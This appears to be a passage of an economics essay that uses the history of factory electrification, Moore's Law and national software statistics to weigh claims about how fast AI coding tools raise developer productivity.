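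The first manufacturers to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The mill could now use cheap water power from a dam upriver, but the work inside did not change.

In the 1890s some manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short line shaft. Devine calls this "group drive". General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, was probably the first large example, with 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Managers could shut down one department while the others kept running, and they could put departments in separate wings. Group drive typically used 20% to 25% less coal than a steam engine turning the shafts directly. But fuel for power made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs,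 so the saving lowered total costs by less than 1%.

The last step, "unit drive", put a motor on each machine and removed the shafts altogether. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. Cranes could travel overhead where belts had been in the way, and roofs could be lighter because they no longer held up heavy shafting. The factories were also cleaner and better lit, and operators could control machine speed more precisely. The US Government Printing Office found room for 40 more presses in the same floor area.

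Unit drive did little to make power cheaper. Each motor had to be strong enough for its own machine's heaviest load, so a factory often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as with group drive. Devine estimates that driving machinery, including equipment, labour and energy, accounted for less than 10% of production costs and probably nearer 5%, so even free power would have saved a manufacturer little. Yet F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor who summarised manufacturers' reports in 1901, found that electric driving often raised output by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as the shafts and belts.

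Such reports probably overstate the usual gain. They came from engineers and early adopters speaking at technical meetings. Some of these speakers sold electrical equipment, and manufacturers with disappointing results had less reason to speak. But the speakers agreed that the saving on power was the smaller part of the benefit.

Zhao tells a similar story about mills and steam engines, but according to Devine's account, the story fits electricity much better. American manufacturers who switched from water to steam before 1870 did so mainly because of cost and location, and they made no changes to their factories comparable to those that came with electricity.

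### Why it took forty years

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. The surge in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s, about forty years later. The economic historian Paul David's paper *Computer and Dynamo* (1991) made this delay famous and offered it as a reason to be patient with computers. Narayanan and Kapoor now use the same history to argue for patience with AI.

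Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power for factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. These figures include motors that turned old line shafts. Nobody collected statistics on unit drive, but Devine concludes from textbooks and engineers' debates that it became the most common form of electric drive only after the First World War. In 1926, an engineer at General Electric still recommended group drive for many uses.

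One reason for the delay was that electricity was expensive for large factories. Small workshops could save money with electric motors as early as 1891, because small steam engines wasted so much fuel. Large steam engines were much more efficient, and the young utilities could not supply power as cheaply. This changed as utilities adopted alternating current, which they could send over long distances, and steam turbines, which produced power more cheaply the larger they were. In 1909, factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, but by 1919 utilities supplied the electricity for 57% of it.

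Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines, which they had always built for belts and pulleys. In 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their models for individual motors, and a textbook from 1928 still described built-in motors as a trend. Alternating-current motors were cheap and simple, but their speed was hard to vary. This mattered less as manufacturers turned to specialised machines that did one job at a fairly constant speed.

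Existing factories were slow to change because few owners would scrap equipment that still worked. Utilities had more success with firms building new plants. A shoe factory in Maine used motors to turn its old line shafts until 1962.

Factory owners who bought motors did not automatically benefit, because someone had to work out how to rearrange the factory. Agrawal and colleagues describe this kind of costly work as "co-invention". In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company, a seller of the new technology, covered part of the cost by offering to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering work for free.

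### Crafts's estimate and its largest component

Crafts estimated in 2001 that electricity added 0.56 percentage points a year to American growth in 1899–1929. His estimate for 1919–1929 alone was 0.98 points a year, almost half of that decade's growth in output per person.

| Percentage points a year | 1899–1929 | 1919–29 |
|---|---|---|
| More capital in electric utilities | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| More electrical equipment in use | 0.09 | 0.05 |
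| TFP growth in electric utilities | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| TFP growth in making electrical machinery | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Spillovers | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| **Total** | **0.56** | **0.98** |

Without spillovers, electricity's contribution in the 1920s falls to about 0.3 points. If the spillovers measure what manufacturers gained by reorganising their factories, reorganisation accounts for about 70% of the total contribution.

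The evidence for them begins with a sudden acceleration in manufacturing TFP, which grew by 0.5% a year in 1899–1919 and by 5.3% a year in 1919–29. In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (1999), David and his fellow economic historian Gavin Wright describe an even sharper jump, to an average of 6%. According to figures in Devine's paper, output per unit of capital also rose by half between 1919 and 1929, after halving over the previous forty years. The rise is what one would expect if factories were getting rid of shafting and heavy buildings, though other improvements could have had the same effect.

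David and Wright compared industries to estimate how much of the jump came from motors. They used a regression to relate how much each industry's TFP growth sped up in the 1920s to how far it had adopted unit drive. The result implied that unit drive added 2.4 percentage points a year to TFP growth in manufacturing as a whole, about half of the acceleration.

Crafts multiplied the 2.4 points a year by manufacturing's share of GDP, roughly 30%, to get about 0.7 points a year for the whole economy. He assumed no spillovers before 1919 or outside manufacturing, so the average over all thirty years is a third as large, or about 0.2 points.

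Some of his assumptions make the totals too high and others too low. The earliest data on electrical capital are from 1925, when it made up a larger share of all capital than before, so the figures for 1899–1929 give it too much weight. But Crafts pointed out that nobody had looked seriously for gains from reorganising offices, which may have been similar to those in factories.

### Lower estimates from newer data

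Bakker and colleagues repeated David's comparison in 2017 with new productivity figures that account for workers' rising education. In their sample of 19 manufacturing industries, productivity growth sped up more in those that increased their electric horsepower per hour of work faster in the 1920s. But the effect was only a quarter of David and Wright's estimate, adding 0.60 points a year to TFP growth in manufacturing. Since manufacturing made up about 26% of the private economy, the economy-wide spillover was 0.16 points, compared with Crafts's 0.7.

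The new estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 19 industries. Its margin of error implies a range for manufacturing of almost zero to about 1.2 points a year, and even the top of that range is only half of David and Wright's 2.4 points.

Both regressions also estimate electricity's effect only from differences between industries, a weakness that more data would not remove. In the results from Bakker and colleagues, an industry's productivity growth would still have sped up by about 2.4 points a year even if its electric horsepower per hour had not grown (the match with David and Wright's figure is a coincidence). Some of this general acceleration may have come from electricity, for instance through better machine tools that every industry could buy. Some was probably a recovery from the First World War, when TFP in many industries had fallen. The regressions could also overstate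 electricity's effect, since well-managed industries may have bought more motors and improved for other reasons. David and Wright did not think technology explained the whole surge, and pointed to changes in the labour market and in management.

Crocker's reports allow a rough check. Suppose unit drive raised a factory's output by 25% with the same workers and machinery. A gain of 2.4 points a year adds up to about 27% over ten years, so practically every American manufacturer would have had to switch to unit drive during the 1920s. A gain of 0.60 points a year adds up to 6%, which would require only about a quarter of manufacturing to switch. Electric motors went from 53% to 78% of factory power in that decade, and some factories that already had motors moved from group drive to unit drive. The share that switched may therefore have been more than a quarter, but it is hard to believe it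 was close to 100%.

In their 2021 survey, Crafts and Woltjer replaced the 2001 figures with much lower ones. They put electricity's contribution at 0.10 points a year in 1899–1919, 0.37 in 1919–29 and 0.20 in 1929–41. The average for 1899–1929 is therefore about 0.19 points a year, a third of the original 0.56.

| Percentage points a year, 1919–29 | Crafts, 2001 | Crafts and Woltjer, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
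| Capital deepening | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| TFP growth in electricity and electrical machinery | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Spillovers | 0.7 | 0.23 |
| **Total** | **0.98** | **0.37** |

The newer figure for capital deepening is probably lower because it excludes the utilities' own power stations and networks. The spillover of 0.23 points is harder to explain, because it is higher than the 0.16 in the 2017 paper. In that paper, 0.23 was electricity's total effect on TFP, including 0.07 points of direct gains. The 2021 table may include the direct gains twice, in which case the total should be 0.30.

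The newer figures deserve more weight because they are based on fuller data and require a less extreme pace of adoption. They put electricity's contribution in the 1920s at 0.37 points a year, which is about half of computing's in 1974–90 and slightly below the 0.41 points that steam contributed in its best two decades, even without spillovers. The older figure of 0.98 had put electricity well ahead of steam and of computing before 1995.

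By the 2017 estimates, electricity accounted for 14% of TFP growth in the private economy in the 1920s. Bakker and colleagues attribute more of the growth to an educated workforce, business research and strong competition, which forced inefficient firms to improve or close. But even on the lower estimates, spillovers were the largest part of electricity's contribution in the 1920s.

There is little sign that the gains from electric motors lasted. When Bakker and colleagues ran the same regression for 1929–41, they found no effect from the motors. This would make sense if rearranging a factory produced a one-time gain, though the Depression makes the 1930s hard to interpret.

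### Cheap power and reorganised factories

Industry figures from Bakker and colleagues for four periods show that progress in generating electricity did not coincide with progress in the factories that used it.

| TFP growth, % a year | 1899–1909 | 1909–19 | 1919–29 | 1929–41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric utilities | 5.0 | 7.6 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| Manufacturing | 0.7 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

Utilities improved fastest in 1909–19, when manufacturing TFP did not grow. In the following decade, manufacturing TFP grew fastest while utilities improved most slowly. The First World War distorts the figures for 1909–19, and cheaper electricity in that decade helped make the later reorganisation of factories possible. Still, a forecast of manufacturing productivity based on the falling cost of electricity would have placed the surge at least ten years too early.

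British experience also suggests that buying equipment was not enough. Between 1907 and 1930, British manufacturers added capital quickly enough that their output per hour could have grown 1% a year faster than in America, but it grew 1.2% a year more slowly. Bakker and colleagues attribute nearly two-thirds of the shortfall to British firms becoming less efficient at using what they had. These figures cover all kinds of capital, so they are only indirect evidence about motors.

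The corresponding test for AI coding is whether firms reorganise to take advantage of cheaper code, which a fall in its price alone does not show. A company that uses coding agents to write the programs it would have written anyway, and leaves its planning, reviews and products unchanged, is like the Taftville mill, which attached a new motor to its old shafts. The most it can save is what it used to spend on writing code. To gain more, it would have to change how it works or what it makes, as manufacturers did when they moved their machines. Software companies have no shafts to remove, so they may do this in much less than forty years, but they still have to work out how to reorganise.

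## Computer chips and Moore's Law

Nothing in the history of steam, steel or electricity improved as fast, for as long, as the computer chip. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that holds many transistors, the tiny switches that computers use to calculate and store data. Moore's Law, which people often cite to convey how fast AI coding tools are improving, describes growth in the number of transistors on a chip, at about 41% a year. Its effect on the economy was much smaller than that rate might suggest.

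### What Moore predicted

Gordon Moore, who ran the research laboratories of the Californian chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) that the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component would keep doubling every year for at least ten years. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but past a certain number, so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. The lowest-cost number was about 50 in 1965, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 in 1975. He also expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970.

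Ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that the doubling had continued. The number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant using space that earlier designs had wasted. Moore thought cleverness could provide only another factor of four, so he predicted that the doubling would slow to once every two years by 1980. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, his newer data also included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips.

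The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* traces the popular figure of 18 months to Dave House, a colleague of Moore's at Intel. House reasoned that if the number of transistors doubled every two years and each transistor also got faster, computer performance would double every 18 months. Moore later protested that he "never said 18 months".

A doubling time of T years means annual growth of 2^(1/T) − 1.

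| Doubling time | Annual growth | Growth in 10 years | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024-fold | Moore's 1965 prediction |
| 18 months | 59% | 102-fold | House's figure for performance |
| 2 years | 41% | 32-fold | Moore's 1975 prediction |
| 2.2 years | 37% | 23-fold | Measured density, 1994–2002 |
| 10 years | 7% | 2-fold | A recent forecast for density |

Someone who uses 18 months instead of two years therefore triples the growth that Moore's Law implies over a decade.

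### Density, speed, cost and usefulness

Density is the number of transistors in a given area. When engineers cut the width of a chip's smallest feature by 30%, the feature's area falls by about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so twice as many transistors fit in the same space. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, calculated that each such step took the industry an average of three years between 1969 and 1993, and 2.1 years between 1993 and 2012. Shrinking alone therefore raised density by about 26% a year in the earlier period and 39% in the later one.

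Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors also switched faster, so new chips had both more transistors and higher speeds. *Moore's Law, past and future*, an essay on the science blog Soft Machines, puts the growth of computing power at about 50% a year from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s. Heat then limited how fast chips could run. In 2006 Intel began to raise the speed of its processors more slowly and to put several copies of the processor, called cores, on each chip. Extra cores help only when a program can divide its work among them. Byrne and colleagues found that the performance of Intel's chips on standard tests improved by roughly 30% a year between 2001 and 2012, well below the earlier pace, although transistor density was still doubling about every two years.

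The cost of a transistor fell for even longer. In *The end of Moore's Law?*, an essay for the OECD, Kressel notes that a transistor sold for $1 in 1960, while a chip with a billion of them now costs less than $3. Over some sixty years, a dollar bought between 35% and 40% more transistors each year. But a new plant for the most advanced chips costs more than $10 billion, and Kressel writes that the cost of making each transistor has started to rise. The smallest transistors now make sense only in products that need the highest performance and sell in large numbers, such as smartphones.

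The value of a faster chip depends on the buyer. Doubling a chip's speed may help a weather forecaster a great deal, but it does nothing for a typist whose word processor already keeps up with the keyboard. Statisticians try to account for this with quality-adjusted prices, which they estimate from what buyers pay for chips of different performance. The results vary widely. The official American price index for microprocessors fell by about 50% a year from the late 1990s to 2007, yet it barely fell in 2012. Byrne and colleagues suspected that Intel had stopped cutting the list prices of older chips and was giving discounts instead, so they used only each chip's price when it was new. A Federal Reserve index that includes their results fell by 36% a year between 2006 and 2011.

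### Density growth since 2020

By Soft Machines' measurements, density doubled every 2.2 years between 1994 and 2002 and a little more slowly until 2009. Chipmakers then kept the trend going for about another decade with transistors that stand up from the silicon like fins. Progress has slowed markedly since 2020. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC introduced its "2 nm" process in 2025, and its transistors are only modestly smaller than those of the previous generation. (The name is a marketing label, and no longer describes the size of any part of the chip.)

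The industry's 2023 roadmap projects one more large step, in about 2031, when manufacturers will double the density by stacking transistors in pairs. After that, it projects more layers but no further shrinking. Kressel reports that industry sources similarly expect density to take ten years to double, instead of two. That is about 7% a year, roughly the rate at which American steel rails got cheaper in the late nineteenth century.

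In September 2022, the head of Nvidia called Moore's Law dead and the head of Intel called it "alive and well," according to The Chip Letter. Transistor density no longer doubles every two years, so in that sense the law has ended, but computing power is still growing by other means. Only a fraction of the advantage of Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI, over earlier models comes from denser transistors. Much of the rest comes from more efficient ways of representing numbers and doing arithmetic. Companies also buy more chips, but this increases their computing power only in proportion to what they spend.

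### How 31% a year became 0.09 points

*Information Technology and Productivity* (Oliner and Sichel, 2002) contains the best-known estimates of how much chips added to American growth. Oliner and Sichel treated the makers of computers, software and communication equipment as separate industries supplied by chipmakers. They inferred each industry's TFP growth from its prices, much as Crafts did for steam power.

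A study that Oliner and Sichel cite found that lower profit margins explained little of the fall in the prices of Intel's processors. Those prices fell by 24.5% a quarter between 1993 and 1999, or by 21% a quarter after adjusting for changes in Intel's margins.

Chip prices fell by 28.9% a year relative to other prices in 1974–90, so a dollar bought about 41% more chip each year, or about twice as much every two years. In 2001, Crafts reported the corresponding TFP growth and the industry's share of output. Multiplying the two gives the industry's contribution to growth.

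| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth in chipmaking, % a year | 30.9 | 22.3 | 49.4 |
| Output share of chips, % | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Growth contribution, percentage points a year | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

The chip industry's productivity grew by almost a third every year, but the industry was so small that this added less than a tenth of a point to national growth. Its contribution rose nearly fivefold by the late 1990s, more because chips had become a larger share of output than because progress was faster. If chips had still been 0.3% of output in 1996–2000, TFP growth of 49.4% would have added only 0.15 points.

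Chips did more for the economy indirectly, by making computers cheap enough for businesses to buy in large numbers. The 2003 working paper version of *Steam as a general purpose technology* uses Oliner and Sichel's figures to total the contribution of all information technology.

| Percentage points a year | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computers, software and communication equipment in use | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
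| TFP growth in making them, including chips | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| **Total contribution** | **0.68** | **0.87** | **1.79** |
| Growth in labour productivity | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

In the late 1990s, information technology added 1.79 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth. This was almost three-quarters of the total growth and more than four times steam's annual contribution at its peak. Software provided about a quarter of the 1.79 points, mainly because businesses were using more of it.

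### Solow's paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow, a founder of growth accounting, joked that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American productivity had been growing slowly since the early 1970s, even as computers spread through offices. Economists called this Solow's paradox and proposed many explanations for it.

The simplest explanation is that there were still too few computers. In 1974–90 the owners of all information technology, including software and telephone equipment, received only 3.3% of business income, so even a very fast increase in the amount of this technology could not add much to growth. Crafts thought the real puzzle was why economists had expected more so soon. Information technology was already providing half of the growth in labour productivity, and steam had taken about 80 years to have its main effect.

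Crafts's answer depends partly on what counts as information technology. Without software and communication equipment, his estimate for 1974–90 falls to 0.46 points a year, not much more than steam's 0.38 in 1850–70 (0.41 with steamships). Solow's joke is also more accurate as a remark about spillovers. A study of 1974–91 by the economist Kevin Stiroh found no sign that industries' investment in computers raised their TFP growth. Crafts accepted that there was a paradox in this narrower sense, since electricity seemed to have had large spillovers in the 1920s.

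Computers may have produced something like a spillover later. Byrne and colleagues estimate that TFP growth outside the industries that make information technology added 0.13 points a year to labour productivity growth in 1974–95, 0.90 points in 1995–2004 and 0.06 points in 2004–12. If computers caused the whole increase after 1995, their spillovers added about 0.8 points a year. This is an upper limit, and surely too high, because other things also changed in those years. Still, a burst of about ten years is what one would expect if firms were reorganising around computers and then finished, as factories seem to have done with electric motors.

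### Why the gain faded

In 2002 Oliner and Sichel expected much of the boom to last, projecting that labour productivity would grow by 2% to 2.75% a year over roughly the next decade. They assumed that chips would improve more slowly than in the late 1990s, but that the chip industry would make up at least as large a share of the economy as before. Labour productivity grew by only 1.56% a year between 2004 and 2012. With revised data, Byrne and colleagues estimated that information technology contributed 0.77 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in 1974–95, 1.50 in 1995–2004 and 0.64 in 2004–12.

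One reason was that manufacturing moved abroad. The share of American business output that came from making computers, communication equipment and chips fell by more than 70% from its peak in 2000. When an American company has its chips made in Taiwan, improvements in the factory no longer count towards American TFP. TFP also grew more slowly in each of the industries that remained.

Offshoring cannot explain everything, because American businesses could still buy the equipment, yet the contribution from using more of it fell by over half, from 0.78 to 0.36 percentage points a year. Robert Gordon, the historian of American growth, concluded that computers had provided a boost lasting about a decade and that most of it was over. Byrne and colleagues agreed that the contribution had faded but thought it might recover, since the boom of the 1990s had also come long after the first personal computers.

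A later estimate suggests that the contribution had hardly faded. ITIF (2016), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, reports that David Byrne and Carol Corrado put it at 1.4 points a year in 2004–14. Byrne also worked on the estimate of 0.64, so the gap reflects different methods and data more than a disagreement between opposing camps. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with productivity growth of only about half a percent a year in 2010–15, because other influences would have had to reduce growth considerably.

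If the lower figures are right, chip density was a poor guide to economic growth. By shrinking transistors, chipmakers doubled density every 1.9 years in 1993–2003 and every 2.3 years in 2003–12, so annual density growth fell from about 44% to 35%. Over roughly the same periods, the contribution of information technology to American economic growth fell by 57%.

### Steam without quality-adjusted prices

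Crafts estimates that quality-adjusted prices added nearly 0.2 points a year to computing's contribution before 1995, which explains a good deal of its lead over steam. He got this figure by comparing American price statistics with those of Britain, where statisticians still used older methods. Measured computer prices fell 7.3 percentage points a year faster in America in 1979–89, and 8.8 points faster in 1989–94.

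Without that addition, information technology's contribution in 1974–90 would drop from 0.68 points a year to about 0.5. Steam contributed 0.38 points in 1850–70, or 0.41 with steamships, so information technology's lead would shrink by more than half. The remaining gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the steam data.

It would be fairer to adjust steam engines for quality too than to ignore the quality of computers, but no one has the prices to do it. Horsepower measures the main thing buyers wanted, but not how smooth or reliable the power was. A full adjustment would probably raise steam's contribution somewhat, but would be very unlikely to close the gap with the late 1990s, when information technology contributed 1.79 points a year.

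### Ten years of Moore's Law in 20 minutes

Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI tools, quotes the technologist Matt Webb, who said AI had cut the development time for one of his projects from four days to 20 minutes. Webb equated this with about ten years of Moore's Law, or "computers getting 10 years better overnight". Conffab's *Happy birthday to the BBC In Our Time podcast, 20 years old today* (2024) also reprints the passage and recommends it to developers.

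The arithmetic works if a day means eight hours of work. Four days are then 1,920 minutes, and cutting that to 20 minutes is a 96-fold improvement, or about 6.6 doublings. These would take 9.9 years at 18 months each, as Webb says, but 13 years at Moore's own rate of one every two years. At the 30% a year by which Intel's chips improved after 2001, they would take more than 17 years. If anything, Webb understated how long computers would have taken to improve that much.

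The more serious difficulty is treating one task as if it were a whole technology. Webb was building a website to help people find old episodes of a BBC radio programme, and the task was to extract guests, reading lists and other details from about a thousand web pages. By his own account, he spent 20 minutes connecting his program to GPT-3, an early language model, and left it running overnight. He estimated that writing the extraction code himself would have taken four days. GPT-3 read the pages directly, so most of that code became unnecessary rather than faster to write. Webb still had to collect the pages and build the site.

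Suppose that tasks like this take up 10% of a developer's working time and that AI makes all of them 96 times faster. The other 90% of the work takes as long as before, so the developer's output rises by 11%. The gain would be almost the same if AI did these tasks instantly. At the Moore's Law pace of doubling every two years, 11% growth takes less than four months. A faster processor also sped up nearly every program that ran on it, at least until the mid-2000s, whereas AI in this example speeds up only a tenth of the developer's work.

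Webb's gain also happened once. To match Moore's Law over the following 13 years, the same kind of task would have to become another 96 times faster, taking about 12 seconds. People write about the tasks where AI helped them most, so one example is weak evidence of the average gain. It may still show that a job too tedious to be worth four days of a hobbyist's time can be well worth 20 minutes, which averages miss. Spreadsheets and other new uses of cheap computing were valuable for similar reasons, but a ratio of times does not measure that value.

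### Density as a benchmark for coding

Moore's Law is a demanding standard because it lasted so long. Kressel says it held for about five decades, and doubling every two years for 50 years gives a 34-million-fold increase. Developers have used language models to write code for only about five years. Even if their productivity had grown by 41% in each of those years, it would have matched the pace of Moore's Law for only a tenth as long as the law held.

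Transistors are also unusually easy to count. A transistor from 1975 and one from 2015 are both switches, so a chip's transistor count means much the same thing in both years. Software has no such unit. A program with twice as many lines as another may be no more useful and may be harder to maintain. A claim that coding productivity is growing by 40% a year could refer to lines written, tasks finished or programs released, and each could be growing at a different rate.

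Demand for chips kept up with supply. Their share of American output tripled between 1974–90 and 1996–2001 even though their prices fell by more than 20% a year throughout, so buyers must have increased their purchases by more than enough to offset the lower prices, as steel buyers did in the nineteenth century. The Chip Letter describes how this demand sustained Moore's Law. Better chips attracted more customers, whose money paid for research and new factories, which made still better chips. The cost of a new factory doubled about every four years, so chipmakers needed ever larger sales. A published target rate also helped, because chipmakers and their suppliers could plan for the same date. AI coding could enter a similar loop if cheaper software keeps attracting new buyers, but this isn't guaranteed.

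The comparison is unfair to coding in one way, because density measures what engineers put on a chip, while a coding gain measured in finished, useful software is closer to what customers pay for. It would be fairer to compare a rise in density with a rise in lines of code, and a fall in the quality-adjusted price of chips with a fall in the quality-adjusted price of software. Software would still have lagged far behind chips historically. Oliner and Sichel cite an estimate that the labour needed to write a thousand lines of code fell by only about 3.5% a year. But software made up 2.7% of American business output in 1996–2001, three times the share of chips, so each percentage point of TFP growth in software added three times as much to national growth as one in chips.

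## Software productivity in national statistics

Software has no natural unit, so economists measure its quantity by the value of the software produced each year, adjusted for price changes. In his March 2026 report on programmers' jobs, Bessen divided this quantity for the United States by the number of software developers to get a rough national series for their labour productivity.

### Output per developer since 2003

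Output per developer grew by 3.9% a year between 2003 and 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by 6.0% a year between 2022 and 2025. Over the whole period it rose by 150%. Total software output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year, so employers needed more developers even though each one produced more. In February 2026 the country had a record 2.5 million developers, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT was released.

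Output per developer doubles in 18 years at 3.9% annual growth and in 12 years at 6%. Under Moore's Law, transistor counts double every two years, which is growth of 41% a year. At that rate, output per developer would have grown by a factor of about 2,000 over 22 years instead of 2.5. But the chip industry now forecasts transistor density growth of only about 7% a year, close to the recent rate for software.

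Bessen calls the recent figures "only suggestive", because three years is a short time. The acceleration is also small so far. Growth of 6.0% a year raises output per developer by 19% over three years, while growth of 3.9% a year would have raised it by 12%. An error of about 6% in the 2025 figure for sales, prices or the number of developers could account for the difference.

Growth has also reached 6% before. *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software Pricing and Developer Productivity Measurement* (Fleming, 2024) made a similar calculation for three American industries that sell software, hosting and programming services.

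| | Growth in output per developer, % a year |
|---|---|
| 2002–07 | 1.0 |
| 2007–10 | 5.7 |
| 2010–15 | −0.8 |
| 2015–20 | 6.1 |

Both fast periods came before developers had useful AI coding tools. From 2007 to 2010, around the 2008 recession, these industries cut the number of developers by 2.2% a year while their real output kept growing by 4.5%. Over the next five years, they hired so quickly that output per developer stagnated. The latest acceleration is a little more convincing as evidence of a new trend, because it came while the number of developers was rising.

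### Brooks's argument

Frederick Brooks, who had worked on the operating system for IBM's 360 mainframes, argued in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that software would never improve at the pace of chips, with "twofold gains every two years". He predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. He thought hardware was the unusual case, since computers had become about a million times better value in 30 years, or 58% a year.

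Brooks starts by distinguishing two kinds of difficulty. "Accidental" (meaning incidental) difficulties come from putting a program into a form that a computer can run, such as writing in a clumsy language or waiting hours for a test to finish. "Essential" difficulties come from working out exactly what the program must do and how its parts fit together. Brooks wrote that the hard thing about building software is "deciding what to say, not saying it". A payroll program, for example, has to handle every tax rule and every kind of contract, whatever language it is written in.

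If accidental work takes a fraction *a* of developers' time, a tool that removes all of it multiplies their output by 1/(1 − *a*).

| Accidental share of the work | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|
| One-sixth | 1.2 times |
| Half | 2 times |
| Three-quarters | 4 times |
| Nine-tenths | 10 times |

A tool that deals only with accidental difficulties can therefore bring a tenfold gain only if those difficulties make up at least nine-tenths of the work. In a 1995 follow-up, *"No Silver Bullet" Refined*, Brooks put the share at "about half or less", which would limit the gain to a doubling. He stressed that this was only his opinion and that measurement could settle the question.

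His prediction was about single inventions. He expected the innovations of 1986 together to bring a tenfold gain if developers worked hard at using them, but by 1995 he thought even that was too optimistic.

### Tenfold in ten years is 26% a year

Growth of 26% a year for a decade multiplies output by ten, so Brooks's prediction can be compared with productivity statistics. These statistics combine the effects of every tool developers use. If measured growth is well below 26% a year, no single tool is likely to have raised productivity that fast, unless something else was making developers much less productive.

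Nothing before AI came close over a full decade.

| | Reported gain | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| High-level languages | at least 5 times | 17%, if a fivefold gain came within ten years |
| Structured programming | 3 times | 12% over ten years |
| Workstations and software tools | 5 times | 17%, if it all came within ten years |
| All tools together, 2003–25 | 2.5 times | just over 4% |

By Brooks's account, the biggest single advance was high-level languages, which let programmers write something closer to algebra or English than to machine instructions. The next two figures are estimates that the software experts Capers Jones and Ed Yourdon gave him for the 1995 chapter, and they may describe organisations that did unusually well. The last row, from Bessen's series, covers the years when open-source software (free for anyone to use and change), cloud computing (renting computers instead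 of running your own), automated testing and faster release methods spread through the industry. Open-source software and cloud computing changed how developers work, but together with everything else they raised output per developer only two and a half times in 22 years.

A tenfold gain takes 60 years at the 2003–22 growth rate of 3.9% a year, and 40 years at the 2022–25 rate of 6.0%. In *"No Silver Bullet" Refined*, Brooks wrote that a tenfold improvement over 40 years would be "hardly magical". That improvement requires growth of 5.9% a year, almost the same as the 2022–25 rate.

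AI could still prove him wrong, but if the decade is counted from 2022, output per developer would have to grow by about 35% a year from 2025 to 2032. A later starting date may be fairer, since coding agents came into wide use only in 2025, the last year in the series.

### Brooks's argument and coding agents

Several programmers have gone back to *No Silver Bullet* to judge what coding agents can do. In *Let's talk about LLMs* (2026), the web developer James Bennett accepts its reasoning and concludes that language models cannot bring a tenfold gain. He cites a rule of thumb from Brooks's 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, which allots five-sixths of a project's time to work other than coding. By that rule, instant coding would raise output by only a fifth. Bennett says he spends most of his own time finding out what people want, planning, testing and reviewing, and he doubts that even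 a twofold gain is still available in many mature kinds of programming. The designer Jorge Arango also presents design as the hard part in *After forty years still no silver bullet* (2026).

Wes McKinney, who created the data-analysis library pandas, is more impressed by the tools. He says in *The Mythical Agent Month* that he hardly writes code any more, and that his agents produce large amounts of it in a language he has never written by hand. For him, accidental difficulty has almost disappeared and the design problems remain. But the agents also create new accidental difficulty by adding unnecessary features and defensive code, and when his projects approached 100,000 lines, the agents began to struggle with what earlier agents had written. He says these problems may look "charmingly quaint in two years".

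Bennett's conclusion goes further than the argument supports. The limit of 1/(1 − *a*) applies to a tool that leaves the essential work untouched, such as a new programming language. Brooks counted specification, design and the testing of a design as essential, and coding agents now do some of each. If half of the work is accidental, and agents remove all of it and halve the essential work, output quadruples. For a tenfold increase, they would have to take over four-fifths of the essential work, which is a large share but not impossible by definition.

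In *Against essential and accidental complexity*, the programmer Dan Luu rejects both Brooks's division between the two kinds of work and the limit Brooks drew from it. The computer scientist David Harel had objected in 1992 by imagining someone making Brooks's prediction in 1952, just before programming improved enormously. Brooks replied that accidental difficulties had plainly dominated in 1952 and no longer did. His reply is fair about the past, but it makes the limit depend on the share of working time spent on accidental difficulties, which he had only guessed at and which may be different now.

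Agents might also save time by making teams smaller. Brooks's Law, from *The Mythical Man-Month*, holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. As Fortune (2026) explains, ten times as many programmers do not produce ten times as much code. This is partly because a team of ten has 45 pairs of people who may need to coordinate, while a team of five has only 10. If five developers with agents can replace ten without them, much of that coordination disappears. McKinney warns that agents add some coordination work back, because separate agents can produce contradictory plans that a person has to reconcile.

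### Prices, in-house software and free software

A comparison with 26% depends on accurate statistics, and software is hard to measure. If companies sell $100 billion of software in each of two years, real output grew only if software became cheaper or better between them. If a price index falls four percentage points a year too slowly, measured productivity growth is too low by about the same amount.

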